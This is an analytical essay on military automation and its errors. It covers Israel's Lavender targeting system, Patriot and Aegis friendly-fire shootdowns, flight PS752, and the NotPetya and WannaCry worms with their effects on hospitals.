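The best-known error rate comes from a check about two weeks into the war, when intelligence staff examined several hundred of Lavender's selections by hand and found that 90 per cent were affiliated with Hamas. If that rate held for all 37,000 people Lavender marked, about 3,700 were marked wrongly. The true number could well be higher, because a lower threshold lets in weaker matches. The check also used the military's own idea of affiliation. One source said the training data included employees of Gaza's Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants.

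After the check, the sources said, officers no longer had to examine the intelligence behind a rating for a junior militant. B. spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly listening to whether the voice on the phone was a man's, since Hamas's military wing has no women. He checked dozens of targets a day. Even a hundred would take only 33 minutes, so a shortage of time can't be the whole explanation. The procedure required very little of officers, and it could not detect a man whom Lavender had marked by mistake. B. said the most common error occurred when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger.

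A tracking program called Where's Daddy? then alerted officers when a marked man's phone reached his family home. Three of the sources said the air force used only unguided bombs against junior militants, to save the expensive guided ones.

### The military's denial

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject much of this. Their statement, first published in June 2024 and updated in October 2026, calls it "completely false" that these systems select targets autonomously or that the IDF uses them for unlawful strikes (IDF, 2024). It describes Lavender as a database that organises existing intelligence about members of armed groups, not a list of people the IDF may attack. Under IDF procedures, an analyst must examine the evidence independently, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target, and a commander decides whether to strike.

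*Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) noted that the two accounts overlap more than the denial suggests. In both, software gathers data and a person approves the result, but the accounts differ on how much work that person did. A regulation can require an independent examination that some units skip under pressure, which is roughly what the New York Times found in interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024) reported that some officers confirmed a target only after hearing him talk about his role in Hamas's military wing. Three officers said that other units treated a listing in Lavender as confirmation. The military replied that this was never its policy and that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone.

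The sources also disagree about how long the practice lasted. +972 Magazine dates the approval for sweeping use of Lavender to about two weeks into the war, but one officer it interviewed said that the mass bombing of junior militants took place only in the first week or two. Another described permissive rules for most of his service. This makes it difficult to estimate how many deaths followed from Lavender's ratings, and the investigation's figure of "thousands" rests on testimony. Sylvia (2025) cautions that nobody can describe the systems' capabilities precisely without access to them, but concludes that the military used AI to expand and speed up its targeting rather than refine it. On balance, the testimony that review was sometimes cursory is credible because officers told two separate teams of journalists similar things, though it doesn't establish that this happened everywhere.

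### How many civilian deaths an officer could approve

According to Kingsley, Israeli procedures have four levels of permitted risk: no civilian deaths, up to five, up to ten, or up to twenty. In earlier wars in Gaza, officers often approved a strike only if they expected no civilian to be hurt, and limits of ten or more were rare. At 1 p.m. on October 7, 2023, the military leadership made twenty the standard and let mid-ranking officers use it, even against the lowest-ranking fighters. An order the next day let strikes endanger up to 500 civilians a day in total, but the leadership removed that cap two days later. From November, it halved the limit for strikes on low-ranking militants who posed no imminent threat.

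+972 Magazine's sources gave similar numbers of 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. Both investigations found that when targeting senior commanders, the military sometimes approved strikes it expected to endanger more than 100 people. One source put the figure at about 300 for an attack on the brigade commander Ayman Nofal.

The American military has used similar ceilings, called non-combatant casualty values. Peter Gersten, a general in the campaign against Islamic State, said the value for Osama bin Laden would have been 30, while for a low-level commander it was typically zero. A strike expected to kill 15 civilians needed special permission from the head of Central Command.

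These ceilings have no basis in the law of war, which requires a separate judgement about each attack. In practice, they determine how senior an officer must be to make that judgement. The Israeli military says its officers still weighed every strike individually. A limit of twenty does not oblige anyone to risk twenty lives, but it lets a mid-ranking officer risk nineteen without asking a superior, while his superiors are demanding more targets.

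The limit on bystander deaths probably mattered more to the possible death toll than Lavender's error rate did. By the reported figures, one of every ten men marked would be the wrong man, while the limit allowed 150 to 200 bystanders to die in the ten strikes. People chose that limit, and Zach Campbell of Human Rights Watch made a similar point in +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare*, saying that how the military uses such systems comes down to "human decisions".

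A ceiling also depends on an estimate of how many people are in the building. Early in the war, officers often made this estimate with a simple model. The military divided Gaza into 620 sectors and compared phone activity in each with its prewar level. Officers then assumed that a building had emptied at the same rate as its sector. If 40 people had lived in a building and a quarter of the sector's phones were still active, the estimate was ten. The model failed when people had no electricity or crowded together for shelter, and American special operations officers repeatedly warned that its estimates were badly wrong.

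### Israeli hostages killed in Gaza

Odenheimer, Bergman and Sobelman's *War in Gaza led to deaths of more than 3 dozen hostages* (2025) counted 41 hostages killed since their abduction, some by Hamas and some by Israeli air strikes. An investigation by the Israeli newspaper Haaretz linked 20 hostage deaths to Israeli military operations in the first 601 days of the war, according to Daily Sabah's *Israeli ops killed at least 20 hostages in Gaza, report says* (2025). That number includes hostages whose captors killed them because Israeli forces were operating nearby, so it overstates the number killed by Israeli weapons.

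The clearest case of death in an air strike is that of Corporal Nik Beizer, Sergeant Ron Sherman and Elia Toledano. On November 10, 2023, the air force targeted and killed Ahmed Ghandour, the commander of Hamas's northern brigade, in a tunnel complex. Five weeks later, troops recovered the three hostages' bodies from the same tunnel. The IDF's *Summary of the Investigation Into the Circumstances of the Deaths* reports a "high probability" that the strike killed them, though investigators could not be certain. The military had no information that hostages were in the complex and some information that they were elsewhere, so it had not marked the area as one where hostages might be.

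Pathologists found no gunshot wounds or other trauma on the bodies of the three hostages, according to The Express Tribune's *Israel admits three hostages 'likely' killed by IDF's airstrike in Gaza* (2024). The Israeli military's summary gives no exact cause of death, but gas is a possible cause. According to +972 Magazine's *Bomb the area, gas the tunnels*, which draws on conversations with 15 intelligence officers, the military deliberately used the toxic by-products of bombs to suffocate militants underground.

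On December 15, 2023, Israeli soldiers in Gaza City shot and killed Yotam Haim, Alon Shamriz and Samer Talalka, hostages who had escaped from their captors. The military later acknowledged that the three men had been waving a white flag, according to WPR's *Israel’s military says hostages waved a white flag before being killed*. The soldiers who made this error could see the people they were shooting at.

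Six more hostages died in a tunnel in Khan Younis in February 2024. The military had lost track of them before it bombed targets close to the tunnel on February 14. All Israel News reports that the strikes had all the required approvals. Investigators thought the captors most likely shot the hostages around the time of the strike, but they could not rule out other sequences of events. According to The Jewish Press (2024), the military said it had "not even a suspicion" that the hostages were nearby and would otherwise have cancelled the attack.

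None of these investigations names an AI system. The closest published link is a general claim reported by The Wire. Intelligence sources told +972 Magazine and its partner Local Call that the bombing policies, including the use of AI to generate more targets, had put hostages in danger. The claim is plausible, since more strikes in the same territory mean more chances to hit a hidden captive. But it does not connect Lavender or the Gospel with any particular death, and Ghandour was a senior commander whom the military would have hunted without either system.

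### Why a score for militants misses hostages

Lavender's ratings measure how closely a person resembles known militants, and the Gospel does something similar for buildings. A building's high score doesn't show whether a captive is in the basement, because the software measures something else. A hostage also has no phone, sends no messages and does not appear in old records of who lived there. The Israeli model for counting civilians did not account for hostages either. If it estimated that ten civilians were in a building, the estimate would still be ten with three hostages in the basement.

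Hostages can be in greater danger at targets with high scores. American and Israeli officials have said that senior Hamas leaders may surround themselves with captives, according to Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Three hostages were likely killed in November by Israeli strike, IDF Says*. Suppose that one in five commanders' tunnels holds a hostage, instead of one in fifty as in the earlier example. If surveillance still misses nine hostages in ten, seeing nobody lowers the chance that a hostage is there only from 20 per cent to about 18 per cent. A system that ranks targets by the enemy's seniority would put these tunnels at the top of its list, and the military has accepted the most civilian deaths for such targets.

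An AI agent could also search for hostages by comparing food deliveries, guard rotations and intercepted conversations across hundreds of sites, and it might find a pattern that analysts had missed. Training it would be difficult, though, because Israel had records of many known militants but few confirmed locations where Hamas was holding people. The agent would have to report how little evidence it had about a site as well as what it had found.

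### What a list of hostage locations can prevent

The Israeli military keeps a record of areas where it suspects there are hostages, and says it does not strike those areas. This record has almost certainly saved lives. According to Daily Sabah, Haaretz found that the military had called off hundreds of strikes because of concern about hostages nearby. The military in effect permits no hostage deaths in those areas, while its ordinary limit for Palestinian civilian deaths was up to twenty, even though the law protects civilians of every nationality equally.

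Software can enforce such a list by blocking plans for strikes inside a marked area or within a set distance of it. That would stop an officer or an agent from overlooking a known location. It would not have saved Beizer, Sherman and Toledano, because their tunnel was not on the list, and the information that placed them elsewhere made the tunnel look safer to bomb. Old location data also could not have protected the six hostages in Khan Younis, who had moved, or the three men in Gaza City, who had freed themselves.

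A longer list of possible hostage locations would protect more people. The Israeli military could have marked every tunnel that might shelter a senior commander until it had evidence that no hostages were inside. It would then have had to let some commanders live, and Hamas would have had even more reason to keep captives beside them. These are serious objections to permanently banning attacks on such tunnels, but not to requiring a more senior officer to approve them. A list should at least distinguish places that somebody has checked recently from places with no information, so that an agent does not treat both as free of hostages.

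### When the intended target is a citizen

Unlike Weinstein and the Israeli hostages, who died in attacks on other people, Anwar al-Awlaki was himself the target. US officials said al-Awlaki, a Muslim cleric born in New Mexico, helped plan attacks for al-Qaida's branch in Yemen, including an attempt to blow up an airliner over Detroit on Christmas Day 2009. An American drone killed him in Yemen on September 30, 2011, along with Samir Khan, another American. Two weeks later, a separate strike killed al-Awlaki's 16-year-old son Abdulrahman, also a US citizen. The government later said it had not specifically targeted Khan or Abdulrahman.

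Al-Awlaki's American citizenship made no difference under the law of war, because a member of an enemy force is a lawful target whatever his nationality. Under US domestic law, however, the Fifth Amendment forbids the government to deprive a person of life "without due process of law", and a federal statute makes it a crime for one American to murder another abroad.

The Justice Department addressed both problems in a secret memo of July 2010, which a court forced it to publish in redacted form in 2014. Its lawyers argued that Congress had authorised force against al-Qaida in 2001, and that a killing within that authority and the law of war was not the kind of murder the statute prohibits. On due process, they weighed al-Awlaki's interest in his life against the government's interest in protecting other Americans. A department white paper leaked in 2013 set out three conditions for killing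 a citizen who was a senior operational leader of al-Qaida. An informed, high-level official had to have determined that he posed an imminent threat of violent attack, capture had to be infeasible, and the operation had to comply with the law of war.

Critics, including the American Civil Liberties Union, objected that the same branch of government accused al-Awlaki, judged the evidence in secret and killed him, without giving him a chance to respond. They also said the white paper stretched the word "imminent", since it did not require clear evidence of a specific attack in the near future. Al-Awlaki's father had sued in 2010 to stop the killing. A federal judge dismissed the case, holding that the father had no standing and that the courts could not decide such a question. However, he found it odd that the government needed a judge's approval to wiretap a citizen abroad but not to kill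 him.

Attorney General Eric Holder replied in March 2012 that the Constitution guarantees due process, which is not always judicial process. He argued that courts are badly placed to judge a threat that changes by the hour, or whether soldiers can capture someone in a remote part of Yemen. This argument is convincing for a citizen who is firing at American troops, but less so for al-Awlaki, who lived for 14 months after the date of the memo. In that time, a judge could have examined the evidence that he was an operational leader, even if the military still decided when to strike.

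The safeguards in the white paper apply only if somebody knows the target is a citizen. Nobody had applied them to Farouq or Gadahn, because the officials who approved the strikes did not know the two men were there. A system like Lavender could make such cases more common if it marks people by their behaviour and contacts and has no reliable record of nationality. Even where the record is correct, an official who approves a name after looking at a rating for 20 seconds has not made the informed determination that the Justice Department described.

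## Air defences that shot down their own aircraft and citizens

Air-defence crews often can't wait for more evidence, as planners of a strike on a building or tunnel usually can, because a missile on their radar may arrive within a minute or two. Armed forces therefore automated air defence decades before anyone proposed AI agents for targeting, and it has the longest record of any kind of weapon of computers helping to decide when to fire. In several cases, crews shot down their own side's aircraft, and in another, Iran shot down an airliner carrying many of its own citizens.

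### How a radar track becomes a target

A radar repeatedly measures an object's position, and a computer combines the measurements into a track that gives the object's speed, height and direction. The software compares the track with stored profiles of aircraft and missiles and labels the object. In an exchange called identification friend or foe (IFF), the system also sends a coded radio query, which a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer with the right code. An object that does not reply could be an enemy missile or a friendly jet with a broken transponder.

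Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system since the early 1980s, has two modes. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an Army research psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, traces the logic of the automatic mode to Safeguard, an American missile defence system of the 1970s. A mostly automatic response made sense for Safeguard, which was meant to stop nuclear warheads at the edge of space, but Patriot works lower down, in skies crowded with friendly aircraft.

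The Army at first told units not to use Patriot's automatic mode. It changed its view during the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraq fired Scud ballistic missiles that moved too fast for people to control each step of an interception. Hawley heard of several near misses with friendly aircraft in that war, but Patriot shot none down, and the Army ended the war confident in the automatic mode.

### The British Tornado

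At 2:48 a.m. local time on March 23, 2003, in the first days of the Iraq war, an American Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The most detailed public account is the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004).

The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The software's criteria for such missiles were very broad because they covered types from all over the world, and a descending Tornado jet met those criteria. The inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

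IFF could have corrected the label in two ways, but both failed. The Tornado should have answered an encrypted query, but its transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. Ground staff had found it working before the engines started. All coalition aircraft also used simpler, unencrypted codes, but the battery had not loaded them. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio. This limited contact may be why they did not have the codes, and it left them with little information about the surrounding airspace.

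British investigators found that the crew had about a minute to decide. ARI, an American advocacy group, gives less than ten seconds, but the investigators' figure is more reliable because they had witness statements from both countries. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have changed the label as the Tornado's flight path changed. But the crew believed a missile was about to hit them, so waiting would have seemed reckless, and Patriot crews trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

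US Central Command concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Central Command found no negligence and blamed the Tornado's transponder. The British inquiry agreed that the crew had followed the rules but listed those rules among eight contributing factors, along with the training, the software's criteria and the planning of aircraft routes. The British explanation is more useful for preventing another accident, because transponders will sometimes fail.

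### The Navy F/A-18

After the Tornado was shot down, Patriot units began keeping their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready status. Commanders apparently wanted each target checked again before a launch.

On April 2, a Patriot missile killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a 30-year-old US Navy pilot, in his F/A-18C near Karbala in central Iraq. UPI (2003) reported that in his last e-mail home, White wrote that avoiding American Patriots was one of his main concerns.

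According to Hawley, radar interference had produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. But the batteries under him were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. Its missile, a new type with its own seeker, found White's jet while searching for the false target.

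Central Command's summary described a battery that mistook the jet itself for an Iraqi missile, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. Hawley had also written in 2007 that the system misclassified the jet. The Army's inquiry reports are classified, so outsiders cannot determine which version is right.

If Hawley's later account is correct, the new human step that the Army had added as a safeguard contributed to White's death. The director thought the step meant preparing to fire, but it made the machine fire. An Army board wanted to reprimand the director for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

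### Two friendly aircraft in eleven engagements

The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory committee, counted nine Patriot engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles, at least eight of them successful, and two firings at coalition aircraft. Friendly aircraft were the targets in two of these eleven engagements, or 18 per cent. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives the same figure. Eleven engagements are too few to predict the share in another war. In a third incident, the crew of a US aircraft fired on a Patriot battery that they mistook for an enemy one.

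Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during those 30 days, so Patriot shot down only one aircraft for every 20,500 flights. The friendly-fire share was still high because there were about 4,500 friendly flights for every enemy missile. Keeping the share at 1 per cent with nine real missiles would have required an error rate of roughly one in 450,000 flights, about 22 times lower. Any automated system that searches for a rare enemy among many friends has this problem, whether or not it uses AI.

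### Training, trust and the inquiries' recommendations

The general in charge of the Army's air-defence centre, who was worried about what he called "absolute trust in automation", asked Hawley's team to find out how Patriot units had reached this point. The problem had been building for more than a decade. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), operators had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills needed to track everything else in the air.

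Hawley found that the Army had also put inexperienced people in key positions and drilled them in routines that gave them little practice in judging unusual cases. Operational tests had already shown that Patriot could misclassify aircraft, but the crews' training did not cover this. Hawley had warned the Army in 1992 about relying too much on the automatic mode. The Army's own board called Patriot "too lethal to be placed in the hands of crews" with such limited training.

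The crews showed automation bias, which psychologists have also found in experiments. They trusted the machine partly because their instructors had taught them to. The crew that shot down the Tornado was also cut off from its headquarters, so the machine's label for the aircraft was most of the evidence it had.

The inquiries recommended changes to equipment, airspace and training:

- The Defense Science Board wanted the Pentagon to repair the encrypted IFF system, whose poor performance in exercises was well known, and to set up safe corridors for returning aircraft. It also called for better data links between air defences and more operator control over Patriot's main actions.
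- British commanders wanted every aircraft to test its IFF with a control authority after take-off, and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure.
- Hawley's team asked the Army to give soldiers the final decision on firing and to build more expert crews.

By 2017 the Army had increased oversight of firing decisions and taught operators to question the system's labels, but Hawley thought training was still too short. Errors like those of 2003 still occurred in tests when events didn't follow the script.

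The most drastic change came straight after White's death, when the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly to wait for approval, so Hawley says the order in effect took Patriot out of the war. Luckily, Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop. Holding fire can also kill a country's soldiers, as happened in 2026 when an Iranian drone evaded defences and killed six Americans at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait, according to ABC News' *Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait evaded US defenses* (2026).

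### Ukraine International Airlines flight 752

In the early hours of January 8, 2020, Iran fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops, in response to the US killing of General Qassem Soleimani five days earlier. Iranian air defences were then on alert for an American counterattack, while Tehran's main airport stayed open. A few hours later, a Revolutionary Guard unit shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 a few minutes after take-off, killing all 176 people aboard. Many were Iranian citizens, including dual nationals who lived in Canada.

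Iran denied responsibility for three days. Its civil aviation authority later reported that the crew had failed to realign their radar after the unit moved to a new position, which left the radar's bearings wrong by 107 degrees. An airliner on a normal route out of the airport therefore appeared to be flying in from a different direction.

The operator took the airliner for a threat and tried to report it, but his message did not reach the command centre. The unit's procedures required approval to fire, but he launched one missile without it and a second about half a minute later. A Revolutionary Guard commander said the operator had mistaken the airliner for a cruise missile and had about ten seconds to decide.

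Iran controlled most of the evidence, so its account warrants some caution, particularly where it blames one crew. A Canadian government team reported in 2021 that it had found no evidence of a premeditated attack, but it held senior Iranian officials responsible for leaving the airspace open and for poor control of their air defences.

The available evidence suggests that the Tehran shootdown was mainly human error with an older system. The weapon was a Russian-made Tor, a short-range missile launcher designed in the Soviet period, and there is no sign that its software chose the target or fired by itself. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), a study of how automation has reduced the operator's role in air defence, discusses the case alongside the Patriot shootdowns. The Patriot cases support the study's argument better because Patriot's software mislabelled the aircraft,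 while in Tehran a person misjudged a track that his own crew's mistake had distorted.

Even so, the same circumstances could mislead an AI agent. An agent with a working data link could have checked the track against the airport's departures almost instantly, but without the link it would have had only the misaligned radar and an expectation of attack. It would then have needed a firm rule to hold fire when it could not reach anyone, and a government that expects an enemy to jam its communications may be unwilling to set such a rule.

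### How the Navy uses Aegis

Aegis, the system that connects a US warship's radars to its missiles, can also fire automatically. In his book *Army of None* (2018), the former Pentagon official Paul Scharre says that Navy crews write rules, called doctrine statements, for how Aegis should treat radar tracks with a certain speed, height and direction. For example, a captain could let Aegis fire by itself at sea-skimming missiles heading for the ship but require a person's approval for everything else. A separate switch blocks all launches. Patriot's automatic mode, as Hawley describes it, was mostly all or nothing and gave operators few chances to influence an engagement.

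The Navy's approach is better suited to crowded airspace because the captain can reserve automatic fire for targets that are hard to confuse with an aircraft. But it depends on people reading their displays correctly. In July 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. The Navy's investigation found that the ship's computers had correctly shown the airliner climbing, but the crew believed it was descending to attack.

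In December 2024, the crew of the USS Gettysburg, a cruiser with the Aegis combat system, nearly killed four Americans. The cruiser was defending the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea against drones and missiles from Yemen's Houthi movement. Shortly before 2 a.m. on December 22, the cruiser's crew mistook an F/A-18F returning to the carrier for an anti-ship cruise missile and shot it down with a missile. The two aviators ejected just before impact. About a minute later, a second missile from the cruiser passed one or two plane lengths behind another F/A-18, whose crew were preparing to eject.

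The captain decided to fire, but the information he received was poor, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, which draws on the Navy's investigation. The ship's identification friend or foe (IFF) system was failing intermittently, and the sailors on watch did not know it. The data link that shares aircraft positions had also been dropping out, and a helicopter landing had forced the crew to reduce their radar coverage until shortly before the launches. People aboard ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire.

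The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier's group and had not helped plan that day's air operation. The Navy emphasised these human causes in its public summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), and did not mention the faulty equipment. The investigators held the captain responsible, finding his decision wrong given all the information available to him.

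A Navy officer told reporters that the identification friend or foe (IFF) problem also affected other ships, which meant that a single fault could cause the same error across several ships. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies. The main advantage of Aegis over Patriot is finer control over automatic fire, but this does little good when the captain himself orders the shot based on bad information.

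### The American F-15s lost over Kuwait

On March 2, 2026, the third day of the war with Iran, Kuwaiti forces mistakenly shot down three US Air Force F-15Es while Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones were attacking. All six crew members ejected and survived, according to US Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026).

Central Command attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses", which suggests missile batteries on the ground. But *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, cited unnamed sources who suspected a Kuwaiti fighter, and Air Data News relayed reports that a single jet had fired three missiles. If these accounts are right, a pilot probably made the mistake, and the case is poor evidence about automated air defence. It still shows that an ally's forces can endanger American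 crews, whatever rules the Pentagon sets for its own systems.

### From fixed rules to learned models

Engineers wrote the rules that Patriot and Aegis follow, and investigators can trace how those rules produced a wrong label. ARI argues that models trained on examples pose a different kind of risk, because engineers often cannot explain a particular output and accuracy can drop without warning in unfamiliar conditions. ARI's example is Maven's image-recognition software, which had learned mainly from Middle Eastern images and performed poorly in Ukraine until developers added images from there. Lewis (2018) likewise writes in *AI and Autonomy in War* that machine learning depends on the quality and robustness of its training data. For air defence, developers would have few recordings of real missile attacks amid heavy friendly traffic.

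Much of the Patriot and Aegis experience still applies to learned models. A silent transponder or a broken data link would deprive any software of the same information, and a crew trained to trust a label will trust it whether it comes from a rule or a neural network. But with enough detail in the radar signal, a learned model might distinguish a Tornado from a much smaller missile, which Patriot's broad criteria failed to do.

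The difference between readable rules and a neural network is greatest when something goes wrong. British investigators could identify which of Patriot's criteria the Tornado had matched and say how to narrow them. If a neural network had classified the aircraft, they could have replayed the track and got the same result, but they might not have found out why, and retraining the model could have introduced new errors elsewhere. Still, readable rules help only if someone fixes the faults found in them, and the Army had left known classification faults in Patriot for years.

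Learned models therefore depend more heavily on testing, and testing for errors this rare takes a very large number of trials. Under a standard statistical rule, if a system completes n independent trials without an error, one can be 95 per cent confident that its true error rate is below 3/n. Showing that a system would fire on fewer than one friendly flight in 450,000 would take about 1.35 million trials without an error. Only simulation could supply that many, and its designers would have to think of including a transponder that fails silently, a battery whose radios are still in transit and an order to which a launcher responds differently than the officer intended.

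## Cyber attacks that spread back to the country that launched them

Malicious code can keep copying itself for hours after its makers release it, and it may reach machines in their own country. The best-documented case is NotPetya, which the American and British governments say Russia's military released against Ukraine in June 2017. It did damage around the world, including to several Russian companies.

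### NotPetya's path from Ukraine to Russia

NotPetya began spreading on June 27, 2017 through an update to a Ukrainian accounting program, according to Euromaidan Press' *Everything you need to know about the massive Petya cyberattack*. It demanded a ransom, but paying was useless because the code destroyed the data. Fortune (2018) reported that NotPetya mostly hit Ukrainian companies and government bodies, as well as the radiation monitors at Chernobyl, and that it could spread without anyone clicking a link.

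The White House blamed the Russian military for NotPetya in February 2018, hours after Britain did, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018). In 2020 an American grand jury charged six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. Four of them had developed parts of NotPetya, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment* (2020). No court has tested the charges. Russia denied responsibility and pointed out that Russian computers were infected too. Those infections are weak evidence of innocence, because self-spreading code can infect its makers' country even if they don't want it to.

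Reuters' *These Are the Known Targets in the Petya Ransomware Attack So Far* (2017), a list from the day of the attack, includes Russia's largest oil producer Rosneft, the steelmaker Evraz and the lender Home Credit, which closed all its Russian branches. Rosneft and Evraz said their output was unaffected. But in a statement quoted in Bloomberg's *Rosneft Keeps Oil Flowing as Hackers Target Russia, Ukraine* (2017), Rosneft said the attack "could have led to serious consequences" if the company had not switched to a backup system. If so, a Russian military operation might have stopped production at an oil company that the Russian state controls. The Kremlin said the attack did no serious damage in Russia, and there is no evidence that it killed anyone there.

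Estimates of NotPetya's worldwide damage are around $10 billion. Tom Bossert, President Trump's senior cybersecurity adviser at the time of the attack, confirmed to Wired that the White House had assessed the damage at more than $10 billion, as quoted by Xanni (2018). CyberScoop's *US charges Russian GRU officers for NotPetya, other major hacks* gives $10 billion as the top of the range, so the figure is reliable only as an order of magnitude. Figures for individual victims are firmer. The shipping company Maersk lost $300 million, and the Justice Department says a hospital group, a FedEx subsidiary and an American drugmaker together lost nearly $1 billion.

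The day after the attack, the security firm ESET estimated that 80 per cent of infections were in Ukraine. Axios cites ESET but reports the figure as a share of the damage. Ukraine's share of the financial loss may have been much lower, because one infection could cost far more at Maersk than at a small firm in Kyiv.

### Why self-spreading code crosses borders

A worm is code that spreads by itself. From each machine it infects, it looks for other machines it can reach, tries to get into them, and copies itself to those where it succeeds. Each new copy then does the same. Whether a worm gets in depends on the machine's software and passwords, not on which country the machine is in.

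NotPetya got into computers in two ways. It used EternalBlue, a tool that exploited a flaw in Windows. Microsoft had fixed the flaw months earlier, but many owners had not installed the fix. NotPetya also collected passwords from a computer's memory, which put even updated machines at risk, according to SmarterMSP, a trade blog for IT companies.

Company networks then carried the code abroad. An office in Kyiv needs a connection to its headquarters, which may have another office in Moscow. Reuters listed the Ukrainian branches of two German companies, Deutsche Post and Metro, among the victims. Maersk had outages worldwide, and the attack hit 17 of its container terminals, including two in Rotterdam.

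Even if few of a worm's victims are in the attacker's country, the chance of hitting at least one there grows quickly as the worm spreads. If, for example, one in every hundred networks it enters is in the attacker's country, that chance is about 40 per cent after 50 networks and more than 99 per cent after 500. The attacker can lower the chance by making the worm check where it is before doing damage. NotPetya's makers evidently did not do this well enough, because the worm hit Rosneft.

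The journalist Andy Greenberg wrote that the attackers had released a weapon in "a medium where national borders have no meaning" (quoted by a reader of Schneier on Security, 2019). This is slightly overstated, since most infections were in Ukraine, where the accounting program was used. But although the attackers could choose where to release the code, they had little control over how far it spread.

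### The leaked American tool and the hospitals

The National Security Agency (NSA), the main US signals intelligence agency, is widely believed to have developed the EternalBlue exploit for its own operations. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it in April 2017. Other hackers soon built it into WannaCry, a worm that locked computers and demanded a ransom. The United States and Britain later blamed North Korea for WannaCry.

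The WannaCry worm struck on May 12, 2017 and affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to *Investigation* (2017), a report by Britain's public spending watchdog, the National Audit Office. It disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 National Health Service (NHS) trusts, which run hospitals and other services, although the NHS was not its target. The worm locked staff out of devices at 34 trusts. The other 46 reported disruption without being infected, in some cases because they had shut down their systems as a precaution.

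NHS England identified 6,912 appointments cancelled because of the attack and estimated a total of 19,494, based on the usual rate of follow-up visits. Five hospital trusts had to send some emergency patients elsewhere. A security researcher limited the disruption that evening by activating a "kill switch" that stopped the worm from locking more devices. The defenders had made a common-cause error, since all the infected organisations had Windows systems that were out of date or no longer supported, even though the NHS's technology body had sent warnings in March and April.

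Six weeks later, NotPetya infected Heritage Valley, a health system in western Pennsylvania with two hospitals and dozens of smaller sites. Staff lost access to cardiology, radiology and surgery systems for about a week, and to administrative systems for almost a month. The U.S. Department of Justice called this a threat to public health and safety but did not allege that anyone died. It did not specify whether the worm got in through EternalBlue, the American tool, or through stolen passwords, so EternalBlue may not have contributed to the damage.

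The NSA launched neither attack, but it failed to keep a dangerous tool secret. An AI agent built for military hacking could leak in the same way, and might be harder to defend against afterwards. Microsoft's update protected everyone who installed it from EternalBlue, but no single update would protect them from an agent that can look for new flaws.

### How many patients die when hospitals lose their systems

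No study has shown that WannaCry killed anyone. In *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS*, Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues (2019) found that infected trusts admitted about 6 per cent fewer patients during the week of the attack but had no significant change in deaths in emergency departments. Their model estimated 310 such deaths nationally that week, compared with about 321 in a normal week. The margin of error ran from 48 fewer deaths to 27 more, so the study could have missed some two dozen additional deaths. It also excluded deaths on the wards, and Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues call mortality a crude measure of harm.

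*Impact of primary to secondary care data sharing on care quality* reports the one contrary result, that hospitals affected by WannaCry had a mortality index about 7.3 points higher in 2017. If the average on this index is 100, as is usual, a one-week attack could have raised the whole year's figure that much only if deaths that week were nearly five times normal. Hospitals with neglected computers probably had other problems that raised their mortality.

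Better evidence comes from criminal ransomware attacks on American hospitals. In the working paper *Hacked to Pieces*, McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay studied 74 attacks on 163 hospitals between 2016 and 2021, using records from Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for Americans over 65. They compared patients who were in a hospital when it discovered an attack with patients discharged in the previous five weeks, and made the same comparison at hospitals elsewhere in the state that had not been attacked. They found that the attacks raised the share of patients who died in hospital by 0.77 or 1.2 percentage points, depending on the control group, from a base of 3 to 4 per cent. The final version puts the increase at 34 to 38 per cent, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026).

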